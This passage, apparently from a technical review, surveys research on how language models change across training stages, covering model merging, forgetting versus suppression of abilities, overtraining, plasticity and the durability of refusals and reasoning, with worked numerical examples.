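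Lee and colleagues also merged models with other versions of themselves. Merging Tülu 3 with its own DPO variant gave an average score of 64.5, above the base model's 59.3. Merging Qwen2.5-Coder with its instruction-tuned version gave 39.3, against 68.1 for the base. By default, they merge only the feedforward weights, keep the base model's attention layers, and halve the average update. The merged coder therefore isn't on the line between the two coder models, and its feedforward layers may have failed because they relied on attention changes that the merge left out. So the low score doesn't show that instruction tuning moved the coder into another basin.

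In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) place more weight on which tasks the models learned. They fine-tuned copies of several models on eight language tasks and merged all eight with five methods. When they averaged the Qwen2.5-7B copies, accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 94.5% on sentiment classification, but from 78.9% to 19.7% on WNLI, a test of what a pronoun refers to. The task explained the losses much better than the method did. Method still seems to matter somewhat, since DARE lost about 63% of performance on average in this model, compared with 17% for plain averaging.

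Cao and colleagues found that four common measures of conflict between task vectors, such as how often their signs disagree, did not significantly predict which pairs of models would merge badly. The distance between the two models' hidden states (the numbers that pass between layers) did predict this. If two specialists' hidden states are a distance Δ apart on the same inputs, no merged model's hidden states can be closer than Δ/2 to both. Lee and colleagues also found sign conflict to be a poor predictor, even though their own score uses only the weights. The two sets of results are compatible because the measures Cao and colleagues tested are ratios and angles, which largely ignore the size of the updates.

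Even when merging improves a model, the gain is often small. Hitit and colleagues merged up to twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four language models and tested the merged models on sixteen benchmarks. Of six merging methods, only plain task arithmetic reliably beat the base model, usually by less than 1%. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that many reported gains shrink or disappear on tests that require a model to combine skills from different specialist models.

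### What a merge says about basins

The average of two models is the midpoint of the line between them, so if it has low loss on a task, the models probably share a basin for that task. A full check would test other points on the line too. The average of all 72 CLIP copies scored 79.97% on ImageNet, 0.4 points below the best copy, which suggests that most of them shared a basin. The selective averages are weaker evidence because they left out copies that merged badly.

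Adding both task vectors at full strength gives θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B, which is in the same direction from θ₀ as the midpoint between the two models, but twice as far away. In the linear example, the models (2,0) and (1,1) both fit B, and so does every weighted average of them, but their sum (3,1) does not. So addition can fail even when the two models share a basin. Averaging many models can also fail, because an average of eight includes only an eighth of each task vector, which may be too little to preserve what that model learned.

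A successful merge also doesn't mean that the two models generalize alike or will learn the same thing from the next stage. The tiny networks P and R from earlier differed in both ways, even though there was almost no barrier between them.

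## Forgetting across stages: what is lost and what is only hidden

When Sun and Dredze fine-tuned a one-billion-weight model on classification tasks, its scores on writing tasks such as summarizing fell by 61.4% on average. Fine-tuning on writing tasks left its classification scores almost unchanged. The drop in writing scores may be catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of an earlier ability because of training on something else. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether the model lost the ability or stopped using it. A model trained to answer with a single label might still be able to write a summary. If the ability is only hidden, a later stage could bring it back.

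### How gradients conflict

An update on stage B's data changes the loss on stage A's data by approximately

ΔL_A ≈ −η · (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

The update also improves A when the dot product in brackets is positive, meaning the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and makes A worse when the dot product is negative and the gradients conflict.

At the end of stage A, the gradient on A is close to zero, so it conflicts with the gradient on B only after training on B has moved the weights. Suppose a linear model is trained with half the squared error as its loss. Stage A has the input (1,1) with target 2, and training from zero has reached the weights (1,1). Stage B has the input (1,0) with target 3. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first update on B moves the weights to (2,1). The gradient on A is now (1,1) and the gradient on B is (−1,0), so their dot product is −1. The next update on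 B moves the weights to (2.5,1) and raises the loss on A from 0.5 to 1.125. Training on B ends at (3,1), where the model outputs 4 on A's input, twice the target.

The weights (3,−1) fit both examples, and training on both together would have reached them, because A's gradient would have lowered the second weight while B's raised the first. Replay works because including a few of A's examples in stage B adds A's gradient back into the total.

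### Solutions learned in sequence and solutions learned jointly

Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) compared sequential and joint training of image networks in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*. The tasks were handwritten digits rotated further each time, or successive groups of five classes from CIFAR-100. After training a network on the first task (the first solution), they trained one copy on the second task alone (the sequential solution) and another on both tasks together (the joint solution). First-task loss stayed low along the straight line between the weights of the first and joint solutions, and second-task loss stayed low along the line between the joint and sequential solutions. But first-task loss rose along the line from the first solution to the sequential one.

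The two-weight example has the same geometry. Every point between (1,1) and (3,−1) fits A, and every point between (3,−1) and (3,1) fits B, but A's loss rises steadily from (1,1) to (3,1). The sequential solution, (3,1), is 2 from the starting point, while the joint solution, (3,−1), is 2.8 away. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' networks, too, the sequential solution after five tasks was closer to the first solution than the joint one was, although it had forgotten far more. On the rotated digits, sequential training moved along some of the steepest directions of the first task's loss, while joint training moved almost at right angles to them.

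A solution to both tasks can therefore lie inside the first task's basin, but training on the second task alone won't necessarily find it, even if there is no barrier in the way. The linear example has no barrier, yet training on B moves the weights up the side of A's basin.

But when joint training on CIFAR-100 started from different weights, a barrier separated its solution from the first one. In another test, the joint and sequential solutions became more separated as the second task's images got noisier or more of its labels were random.

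Mirzadeh and colleagues also built a training method that keeps the loss low along both lines, using one stored example per class to estimate the loss on earlier tasks. After 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, its average accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 40.4% for plain sequential training, 46.9% for ordinary replay with the same amount of stored data, and 68.8% for joint training. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) reports that ordinary replay also leaves the model in the first task's low-loss region. Developers can therefore keep a later stage in an earlier stage's low-loss region, but these methods do so by including some of the earlier data in the later objective.

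### Erased or suppressed

Training has erased an ability if the model would have to relearn it from scratch, and has only suppressed it if the underlying information is still in the weights. Researchers tell the two apart by briefly retraining the model, changing the prompt, or probing its hidden states.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed a good version of the retraining test. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it facts about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 updates. They then took copies of the model from various points in this last stage, retrained each on questions about half of the old people, and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not contain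 the answers to the test, so a model that had lost those facts would have scored close to zero. Copies taken after the first 150 updates scored nearly 100%, and those taken at the end of the stage still scored 96%.

The test is weaker when the retraining examples teach the ability being tested. Zheng and colleagues also restored a chat model's lost refusals with ten examples, but a model that had never learned to refuse might have learned just as quickly from the same examples. Such a test needs a model like that as a control.

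Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so if a new prompt brings an ability back, the ability must have been there. A failed prompt is much weaker evidence that the ability is gone, because another prompt might have worked. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the model's hidden states. It can detect information that the model never expresses, but it can't show that the model can use that information.

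Sometimes an ability comes back without any of these interventions. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was pretrained on invented biographies and then trained on facts about new people. The answers in the new data overlapped with only one part of the old data. Recall of the other part collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. The old facts never reappeared in training, so the ones the model recalled again must have survived the collapse.

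Palit and colleagues explain this with a much smaller model, in which the internal representations of all facts share a component. Early updates therefore push every representation in the same direction, toward the new answers as a group. Suppose the model gives the correct old answer a score of 5, the next-best old answer 3, and the best new answer 2. If the push adds 4 to every new answer, the best new answer scores 6 and the model gives it, although the correct old answer still scores higher than the other old ones. The network also rescales each representation to a fixed length, so a large shared push shrinks the part specific to each fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this shrinkage makes its answers about them worse, so training reverses the push. The slower decline comes from changes specific to individual facts, which training does not reverse.

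As a check, Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift in a transformer trained on synthetic data, and the collapse disappeared. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored the old facts. A model's score at the end of a stage can therefore depend on whether the stage stopped during the collapse or after the recovery.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

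In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an artificial grammar to study how long a suppressed ability lasts if fine-tuning continues. Each sequence begins as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable rules. The researchers pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six. The loss had no special penalty for using the omitted rules.

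The deleted rules' share of the model's output soon fell from half to almost nothing, starting with the rules closest to the tokens. But the model could still process those rules when they appeared in its input. When the researchers replaced a kept rule in the context with a deleted equivalent, the hidden state used to predict the last token barely changed. This remained true until fine-tuning had run orders of magnitude longer than it took to suppress the rules.

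Suppression and the loss of representations depend on the learning rate η in different ways. With the Adam optimizer, steps are roughly the same size whatever the size of the gradient, so a weight that is consistently pushed in one direction moves a distance proportional to ηt after t updates. If the pushes are random, they mostly cancel and the distance grows only as η√t. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates and found that the time for suppression scaled as 1/η and the time for the loss of representations as 1/η². Tripling the learning rate thus makes suppression three times as fast and the loss of representations nine times as fast. A developer who halves the learning rate and doubles the number of updates should get the same suppression with half as much progress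 toward losing the representations.

Another experiment supports the idea that noise causes the slow loss. When Luo and colleagues changed the objective so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely, the representations deteriorated on the same schedule. Pulling the weights toward their pretrained values delayed or prevented the deterioration, and strong weight decay sped it up.

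The usual tests for hidden abilities can give conflicting results, because an ability can fail the prompting and retraining tests while the representations behind it are intact. After suppression, a probe trained only on kept rules could still identify the symbols behind deleted ones, but prompting the model with a context full of deleted rules did not make it generate them. Retraining on the full grammar restored the higher-level rules much faster than training from random weights did. It restored the lowest-level rules more slowly, even while the probe still worked, because training first had to undo the suppression.

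This retraining experiment is also an example of path dependence in trainability. Networks fine-tuned for different lengths of time all avoided the deleted rules, but they needed different amounts of retraining to recover them. Luo and colleagues ran the experiment with only one random seed. A finer score would also have distinguished the networks before retraining, because those fine-tuned for longer gave the deleted rules lower probabilities.

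They found a similar pattern in a small model pretrained on mixed English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. Well before 100 updates, the model had stopped writing French. After about 100, its hidden states became less useful for distinguishing coherent French from shuffled words, and French became harder to restore. In practice, an ability might stay merely hidden for only a short time, though that time could be longer at a lower learning rate. This experiment used a rate of 0.00006, six times the fine-tuning rate in the earlier weight-decay example. If the 1/η² rule also holds for language, the same drift at the lower rate would take about 3,600 updates. The evidence from larger models is thin. In two code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, the separation between hiding and loss appeared only in some cases.

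### How longer pretraining can increase forgetting

How much a model forgets in one stage also depends on the stages before it. The clearest case is the decline mentioned earlier, which Springer and colleagues found in OLMo-1B and call catastrophic overtraining. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before instruction tuning, but over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks afterwards, about level with a checkpoint pretrained on only 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so the decline did not come from using a rate that suited only the earlier one.

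They use a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first, to explain why more pretraining can make a model worse after later changes to its weights. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ². But if noise with variance γ² is then added to each weight, damage to that feature adds 2dγ²σ to the expected loss, where d is the width of the network. Learning the feature therefore lowers the loss after the noise only if σ is greater than 2dγ². If 2dγ² is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 lowers that loss by 3, while a feature of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Because the strongest features are learned first, past some point only features below the threshold remain, and more pretraining improves the model before the noise but makes it worse afterwards.

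In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) study the learning rate as a possible cause of forgetting. They fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion weights, at a range of learning rates. At equal fine-tuning loss, the models trained at higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their hidden states had moved further from those of the original models.

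Their explanation is that larger steps bring diminishing returns in loss, while the change in hidden states grows in proportion to step size. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the hidden states by 1 degree, and a step twice as large lowers the loss by 0.15 and rotates them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 0.30 then takes either three small steps, which rotate the hidden states by 3 degrees, or two large ones, which rotate them by 4. Models with equal loss may have moved different distances in weight space, so part of the extra forgetting may come just from moving further. Still, a developer who compares only the loss on the fine-tuning data would miss the difference in forgetting.

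Pretraining can affect how much damage fine-tuning does through sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. If the loss in that direction is ½λw², each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. When λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training can't settle there. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which raises this limit and allows the model to settle in a sharper region, where a fine-tuning step of a given size does more damage.

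Rofin and colleagues found the expected pattern in two models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then lowered it. Estimated sharpness stayed steady while the rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The timing suggests a causal link, but the researchers say they cannot claim one because they did not repeat part of the pretraining with a different schedule. They also estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights, a method that can miss a few very steep directions, although they checked the estimate against true sharpness in a model with 14 million weights.

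Learning-rate decay probably isn't the whole explanation. In the small-model experiments described earlier, Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, yet longer pretraining still made the models more fragile. But a longer run also spends more updates at low learning rates, so these experiments don't fully separate the effect of decay from that of longer pretraining. To separate them, someone would have to train one checkpoint further on the same data, with and without decay, and then fine-tune both copies in the same way.

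### When a network stops being able to learn

Earlier training can also cause the opposite failure, loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn a new task. Model P, one of the tiny networks from earlier, is an extreme example. It multiplies each input by two weights, and both weights for the second input are zero. Suppose the next stage trains P on the input (0,1) with target 1. P outputs 0, but the gradient on each of those two weights is proportional to the other one, so both gradients are zero. The first input is 0, so its weights don't change either, and P never learns the example.

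Real networks usually lose plasticity more gradually. Springer and colleagues list several causes proposed in earlier work, including the curvature of the loss, growing weights, and units becoming inactive. Luo and colleagues cite Dohare and colleagues' *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), among others, for evidence that large weights can be one cause. Most of the research Springer and colleagues review used small models or reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much loss of plasticity matters for language models that go through only a few stages.

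An overtrained model usually has the other problem. It still learns the new task but forgets too much. But the two problems can occur together. After instruction tuning, the OLMo-1B checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens also scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, which tests the instruction following that the tuning was meant to teach.

### A memory that survived four later stages

Most of these experiments follow a model through only one further stage, but *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* followed traces of individual documents through four. The researchers matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair at random. They then repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, replacing some of the training text with the chosen documents. They compared this model with the one from the developer's own run, which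 used the same data everywhere else. Both models went through the official SFT, DPO and two rounds of RL, with the same data in the same order. The inserted documents made up only 0.135% of the midtraining tokens, an unusually small difference for a matched fork.

The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of documents in which the model had not been trained on either document before and was then trained once on the chosen one. This raised the probability of each token by about 2.2% on average, relative to the document left out. After SFT, 70% of this effect remained, but the share rose to 90% after DPO and was 89% after RL.

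Documents from training did not become easier to identify after DPO, even though the signal rebounded. The chance that a document from training would score above one left out was 76.7% after midtraining, 73.1% after SFT, 70.8% after DPO and 69.7% after RL. DPO may therefore have enlarged the differences between documents in general, rather than bringing back a suppressed memory of specific ones. The size of the effect for each pair before post-training also had a correlation of only 0.32 with its size afterwards, so the average is much more stable than the memory of any particular document.

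Midtraining erased far more than the later stages did. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of its roughly 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of midtraining, while those inserted after update 20,000 kept up to 82%. The effects that remained had often already survived billions of tokens of further training, which may help explain why they also survived SFT, DPO and RL.

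These results are about one small model's memory of documents, not how it generalizes. The inserted text also made scientific papers that neither model had seen more likely, and this wider effect was larger than the effect of seeing a particular paper. But the survival figures compare the two documents in each pair, which cancels most of this shared gain, so they don't measure how much of the wider effect survived.

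## Models that score alike but respond differently to the same training

Many of the studies so far compared checkpoints that already behaved differently before the later stage. In three experiments from 2026, researchers produced models with nearly the same scores on the ability of interest, gave them the same further training, and found that some lost much more of that ability than others. Lu and colleagues varied the last text a model was trained on before SFT. Sheikh, in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, varied how often a model was trained on the same worked solutions. Feng and colleagues varied when a model was first trained on the data it would later specialize in.

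### Different text at the end of pretraining

The six copies of OLMo-2-1B in Lu and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, differed only in the last 500 million tokens they were trained on before SFT. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. The two kinds of web text had passed different quality filters. All six copies then went through SFT on the same 100,000 examples and DPO on the same 60,000 preference pairs.

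The main comparison is between one of the web copies and the safety copy. After SFT, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%. After DPO, those rates fell to about 57% and 64%. Lu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with other later stages and with Pythia-1B, a model from another family. The table gives refusal erosion, the drop in refusal rate during the later stage, in percentage points.

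| Later stage | Web copy | Safety copy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on preferences scored by AI | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO on votes from users of Chatbot Arena | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| RL on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| RL on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| DPO on AI-scored preferences, Pythia-1B | 25.3 | 10.5 |

The safety copy's refusal rate fell less than the web copy's every time, although it learned both RL tasks about as well. The Pythia copies were less well matched, since the safety copy refused 79.6% of requests before DPO and the web copy refused 84.3%. After DPO, the safety copy refused more than the web copy, at 69.1% against 59.0%. Because the copies started at different rates, this result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

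Even for OLMo, the copies' scores were close but not identical when DPO began. No copy differed significantly from the safety copy after SFT, but a test with three random seeds per copy can easily miss a small difference. An analysis of variance, which checks whether the six averages differ by more than chance, gave a value of 3.3 after SFT, just above the 5% significance threshold of 3.1 for this design, and 16.4 after DPO. As noted earlier, though, the safety copy was not ahead of the web copy before DPO.

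The main result, an 8.2-point gap, also depends heavily on one test. It is the average of the gaps on three sets of harmful requests, which were 3.3 points on AdvBench, 5.2 on BeaverTails and 16.2 on the unsafe part of XSTest. That part of XSTest has only 200 prompts but accounts for about two thirds of the average gap.

Protection depended on the kind of text, though perhaps not only on whether the text concerned safety. The second web copy and the mathematics copy gained no protection. The writing about model behavior contained more refusal phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the safety copy probably did more than memorize ways to refuse. But the synthetic educational text protected refusal strongly on XSTest, and that copy's overall refusal rate after DPO was not significantly different from the safety copy's. Either something other than safety content can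 protect refusal, or three seeds were too few to distinguish these copies.

Some of the protection came from training for longer. A copy that went straight to SFT, without the extra 500 million tokens, lost 37.8 points under DPO. Extra training on ordinary web text reduced that loss by 5.6 points, and extra training on safety text reduced it by 13.8.

### Order and dose

Lu and colleagues tested whether the safety text had to come last by training two more copies on both the safety text and the second kind of web text, in opposite orders. The copy trained on the safety text last lost an average of 20.9 points under DPO, while the copy trained on it first lost 35.9, no better than copies that were never trained on it.

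*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that models generally resisted attacks better after harmless fine-tuning if safety interventions began at the start of pretraining, or a fifth of the way through, rather than later. This appears to conflict with Lu and colleagues' result, but the two are compatible if the interventions continued once they had begun. Those models would also have seen safety data near the end of pretraining, whereas Lu and colleagues' safety-first copy was then trained on 500 million tokens of web text with no safety text mixed in.

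The protection also shrank when Lu and colleagues forked the model later in training. It was 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 at 504 billion and 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 504-billion-token result had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the true effect there could be zero. These figures include test prompts that overlapped with the safety text. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to relative dose, since the 500 million tokens of safety text equal about 1% of the earlier training at the first fork and 0.0125% at the last. At the 49-billion-token fork, 50 million tokens of safety text still had a clear effect, but 5 million had almost none.

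Safety text may also have had less refusal loss to prevent in the fully pretrained model. After DPO, the model's web copy still refused 85% of harmful requests on average, so DPO can't have lowered its refusal rate by more than 15 points. If safety text had prevented a quarter of that loss, as it did at the first fork, it would have preserved less than 4 points. Some of the drop in protection from 9.1 points could therefore be due to a more stable model rather than a weaker dose of safety text.

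A 1% dose at 4 trillion tokens would be 40 billion tokens. That is not much smaller than the midtraining stages described earlier, so a developer could supply the computing power. Finding enough text would be harder, because the safety corpus contained only 219 million distinct tokens and a developer would have to repeat them more than 180 times.

### Refusal without much less harm

The safety copy also kept more of its unnecessary refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless or borderline requests that can look dangerous, DPO lowered the safety copy's refusal rate by 13.5 points less than the web copy's. In the same run, the difference on XSTest's unsafe requests was 13.2 points. The safety text therefore seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse. However, the two Pythia copies refused harmless requests equally often after DPO, so safety text doesn't always have this effect.

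Lu and colleagues also used a classifier to judge how harmful the answers were, and found at most a weak difference between the OLMo copies. One possible reason is that a model this small often fails to give advice that would help someone do harm, even when it doesn't refuse. Either way, we can't assume the 8 extra points of refusal reduced harm by the same amount. The safety copy also scored 0.9 points lower on general abilities.

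### Reasoning learned from repeated solutions

Sheikh found a larger difference after a more ordinary training choice, how many times to repeat the data. Some recipes for teaching a model to reason repeat a thousand or fewer worked solutions many times. Two well-known ones, s1 and LIMO, go through their data 5 and 15 times. Sheikh tested whether this repetition makes the reasoning easier to lose later.

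The experiment used Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved 94.7% of 221 math test problems when made to reason before answering. Sheikh trained it on its own correct solutions to other problems, so the training taught it almost no new math and mainly taught it to reason by default. The original model reasoned first in 39% of its answers, and the trained models did so in all of them.

Each model's LoRA adapter was trained on 4,480 solutions, counting repeats. A "drilled" model saw 579 solutions about eight times each, while a "once-trained" model saw 4,480 different solutions once. The drilled model also saw fewer problems, so Sheikh added a "fresh-solution" model as a control. It saw the same 579 problems as often as the drilled model did, but almost always with a new correct solution.

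All three adapters then received the same further training. The most realistic stage was a single pass over 8,544 everyday instructions with human-written answers. Two stress tests used only 20 updates but tripled the learning rate. One used the same kind of instructions, and the other used puzzles whose target answers contained no reasoning. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems solved when the model had to reason before answering.

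| Model | Handoff | One epoch of instructions | Stress test: instructions | Stress test: bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |

The fresh-solution model saw exactly the same problems as the drilled model and lost nothing, so the damage came from repeating the texts. The amount of repetition also mattered. A drilled checkpoint saved after about three passes lost at most about three points in either stress test, while a model drilled for five passes lost 9.5 points in the instruction stress test.

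The drilled model lost more points than the once-trained one in every repeat on mathematics that continued the same adapter, but the size of the gap varied widely. With other sets of drilled problems, the gap ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points in the stress test on instructions. Nothing Sheikh measured at the handoff predicted which sets would do worst. Training for 60 updates at the original learning rate gave a narrower range of 13.1 to 17.8 points over three runs, so some of the variation may come from the severity of the stress test.

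The results were less straightforward for a model with 35 billion weights. In the stress test on instructions, the drilled model fell from 94.9% to 50.8%, but the original model, starting with a new adapter, fell about as much, from 96.0% to 48.1%. The once-trained model fell only to 91.0%. At this size, training on each solution once seems to have made the reasoning more durable, while drilling did not.

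The 9-billion-weight model's reasoning was suppressed rather than erased. After the stress test on instructions, five updates of reasoning training closed 98% of the gap between the drilled and once-trained models. Twenty updates on reasoning examples with almost no mathematics worked equally well, so the model was probably not relearning mathematics.

Sheikh also tested replay, replacing 6.25% of each batch in the later stage with the model's original training solutions. Over 60 updates at the original learning rate, this reduced the drilled model's extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1. In the stress tests, the drilled model kept 91.5% accuracy on instructions with replay, compared with 59.3% without it, and 55.8% on bare answers, compared with 22.5%.

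These results apply to reasoning the model could already do. When Sheikh taught it a new skill, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7, the harm from repetition was already visible at the handoff. The drilled model solved 37.9% of problems, compared with 66.3% for the once-trained model. In the milder later stage, the fresh-solution model lost the most.

### Why a new adapter helps

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model often gets it with the adapter already merged into the weights, and trains a new adapter on top. In this setup, after one epoch of instructions with the new adapter, the drilled model scored 96.2% and the once-trained model scored 95.2%. Sheikh had expected the drilled model to lose at least 5 points more than the once-trained one in this case too.

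The likely reason is the way LoRA computes its weight changes. When both factors of the adapter's product UV change slightly, the weight matrix changes by about

U·ΔV + ΔU·V

The adapter multiplies U by V, so a change in either factor is scaled by the other. Adam takes steps of roughly similar size whatever the factors' values, so an adapter with larger factors changes the model more at each update. If U and V are single numbers equal to 1, adding 0.1 to each raises their product from 1 to 1.21, a change of 0.21. If U is 2 and V is still 1, the same steps raise the product from 2 to 2.31, a change of 0.31.

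Drilling roughly doubled the size of U. Later updates moved the drilled model's weights 1.6 times as far as the once-trained model's. A new adapter starts at the same size in both models, and training it moved the two models' weights almost equally far.

Sheikh acknowledges that this explanation is incomplete. At the original learning rate, the drilled model's extra loss stayed at about 10 to 13 points between 20 updates and a full epoch, even though its weights kept moving. When the stress test on instructions used a new adapter, the drilled model still lost 9.4 points more than the once-trained one. This result comes from a single run, but it suggests that the drilled weights are somewhat fragile in themselves and that continuing to train the old adapter makes this worse.

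### Target data mixed into pretraining

Feng and colleagues found that models that had seen music in pretraining kept more of their music performance through a chemistry stage than models that had not, even though both had almost the same music loss when the chemistry stage began. The models had 135 million weights and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens, and the music corpus contained between 30 and 300 million tokens.

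Every model trained on music until it stopped improving, so models that had already seen the music in pretraining may have stopped sooner. A shorter music stage might itself have made the music knowledge more durable, for example by moving the weights less. The comparison with a fixed total number of music tokens has the same problem, because models that saw more music in pretraining were given a shorter music stage by design.

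Feng and colleagues ran a broader experiment that makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. They varied the learning rate and other settings in the second stage and the learning rate in the third, and recorded the best combinations of performance on old and new data for each kind of pretraining. They did this for four training sequences, with music or general instructions as the target data and music, chemistry or instructions as the final stage. In all four, models with early exposure retained more of the target data at the same loss on the new data.

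In models with one billion parameters, early exposure improved retention when the target was music or the Tülu 3 instruction data, which include safety examples. It made no noticeable difference when the target was FLAN, an older instruction dataset.

They also looked for the same pattern in a released model, OLMo-2-7B. They couldn't change what this model had seen in pretraining, so they used the base model's loss on each of 50,000 SFT examples to measure how familiar the example was. When they trained the SFT model on chemistry, it forgot familiar examples about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones, even among examples it had performed equally well on before. This is a correlation, and the low-loss examples may simply be the ones written in common, predictable language.

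### How early exposure could protect an ability

Feng and colleagues explain the benefit with a two-layer linear network. Some of its features are useful only for the target data, while others are shared with pretraining and the final stage. A network not yet trained on target data has learned none of the target-only features, and in this model a feature that starts at zero stays at zero. The second stage therefore has to change shared features, which the final stage then changes back.

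We can see this in the tiny network from earlier, which computes u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂. Suppose pretraining and the final stage both use the input (1,0) with target 1, and the music stage uses (1,1) with target 2. Without early exposure, pretraining ends with u₁v₁ = 1 and u₂v₂ = 0. Music training can't change u₂v₂, because both of its weights are zero, so it raises u₁v₁ to 2. The final stage lowers u₁v₁ back to 1, so the output on the music input falls from 2 to 1.

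Now suppose early exposure had already raised u₂v₂ to 0.5, with the two weights in each pair equal. Music training increases both products in proportion, to 1.33 and 0.67. The final stage lowers the first product to 1 but doesn't change the second, because the final-stage input doesn't use it. The output on the music input falls only to 1.67. Both networks fitted the music example perfectly before the final stage, but the one without early exposure forgot three times as much.

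A wider test between training stages would have distinguished these two networks, because on the input (1,0) one outputs 2 and the other outputs 1.33. A developer who tests only the ability just taught could therefore miss damage to shared features that would have predicted the later forgetting.

In the theory, a small amount of early data can be enough because the network learns stronger features first. If a feature has strength 20 in the target data and those data make up 5% of pretraining, its effective strength is 1, so the network will learn it before any shared feature with strength below 1. In *Learning to Remember*, an undergraduate thesis on the same experiments, Feng (2026) describes the theory as an illustration of a possible mechanism, not a proof about modern language models. Feng also notes that the experiments use distinct kinds of data for the second and third stages, so they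 don't show whether early exposure would help if the two conflicted.

### Comparing the explanations

No single explanation fits all three experiments. Larger updates probably account for much of the drilled model's loss, but Lu and colleagues' web and safety copies had equally large updates during DPO. Their hidden states also changed by similar amounts, and a probe for a direction linked to refusal did not cleanly separate them. The one small difference was in their outputs, where the safety copy's predictions on held-out preference data changed by about 10% less. This may or may not be related to its 25% smaller loss of refusal.

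Feng and colleagues' theory might apply to refusal. The safety text covered the same kinds of requests as the refusal examples in SFT, so the safety copy may have learned those examples with features that DPO used less. But in the theory, training doesn't change specialized features it doesn't use, so web text shouldn't have removed the protection as it did in the order test. Real web text might still have used some of the same features. Measuring each copy's loss on the refusal examples just before SFT would show whether safety text had lowered that loss and whether web text then raised it.

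A hidden difference in how close the copies were to complying could also explain the refusal result. It can't explain Feng and colleagues' main result, because they measured loss, which changes continuously instead of crossing a threshold.

In Sheikh's experiment, the models' outputs already differed at the handoff, even though their accuracy did not. The drilled model assigned about 10% lower probability per token to the original model's solutions, mostly because it had become too confident in its most likely choices. The once-trained and fresh-solution models showed almost no such change. To test whether overconfidence caused the fragility, Sheikh trained another model once on solutions sampled to favor likely choices. Its outputs shifted three quarters as far as the drilled model's, but it lost less than two extra points in each stress test, so a developer who used the shift as a warning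 sign would have rejected a robust model.

The distance the adapter had moved the weights was a better sign of later losses. Across 18 models, the adapter had moved the weights by 2.0% to 2.8% in those drilled for about eight passes, and these models later lost 12 to 62 points in the stress test on instructions. In the others, it had moved the weights by at most 1.2%, and they lost at most 1.7 points. However, Sheikh made this comparison after seeing the results, and within the drilled group the distance did not predict the size of the loss. The number of passes, which the developer already knows, would have separated the models equally well.

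### Handoff scores and later gains

A model's scores before a training stage can also be a poor guide to how much it will gain from that stage. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) challenges the common assumption that the best model after SFT will also be the best after RL. According to Sheikh's summary, more passes over the SFT data can produce a model that is better before RL but worse after it than one trained with fewer passes.

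*No Second Run* proposes measuring how quickly a model improves with more post-training data, which it calls learning aptitude. For most of the models it covers, scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Suppose one model scores 40 after a small trial and gains 5 points for each tenfold increase in data, while another scores 35 and gains 8. The second model overtakes the first after about a 46-fold increase, so choosing between them by the small trial alone would give the worse model for a long training run.

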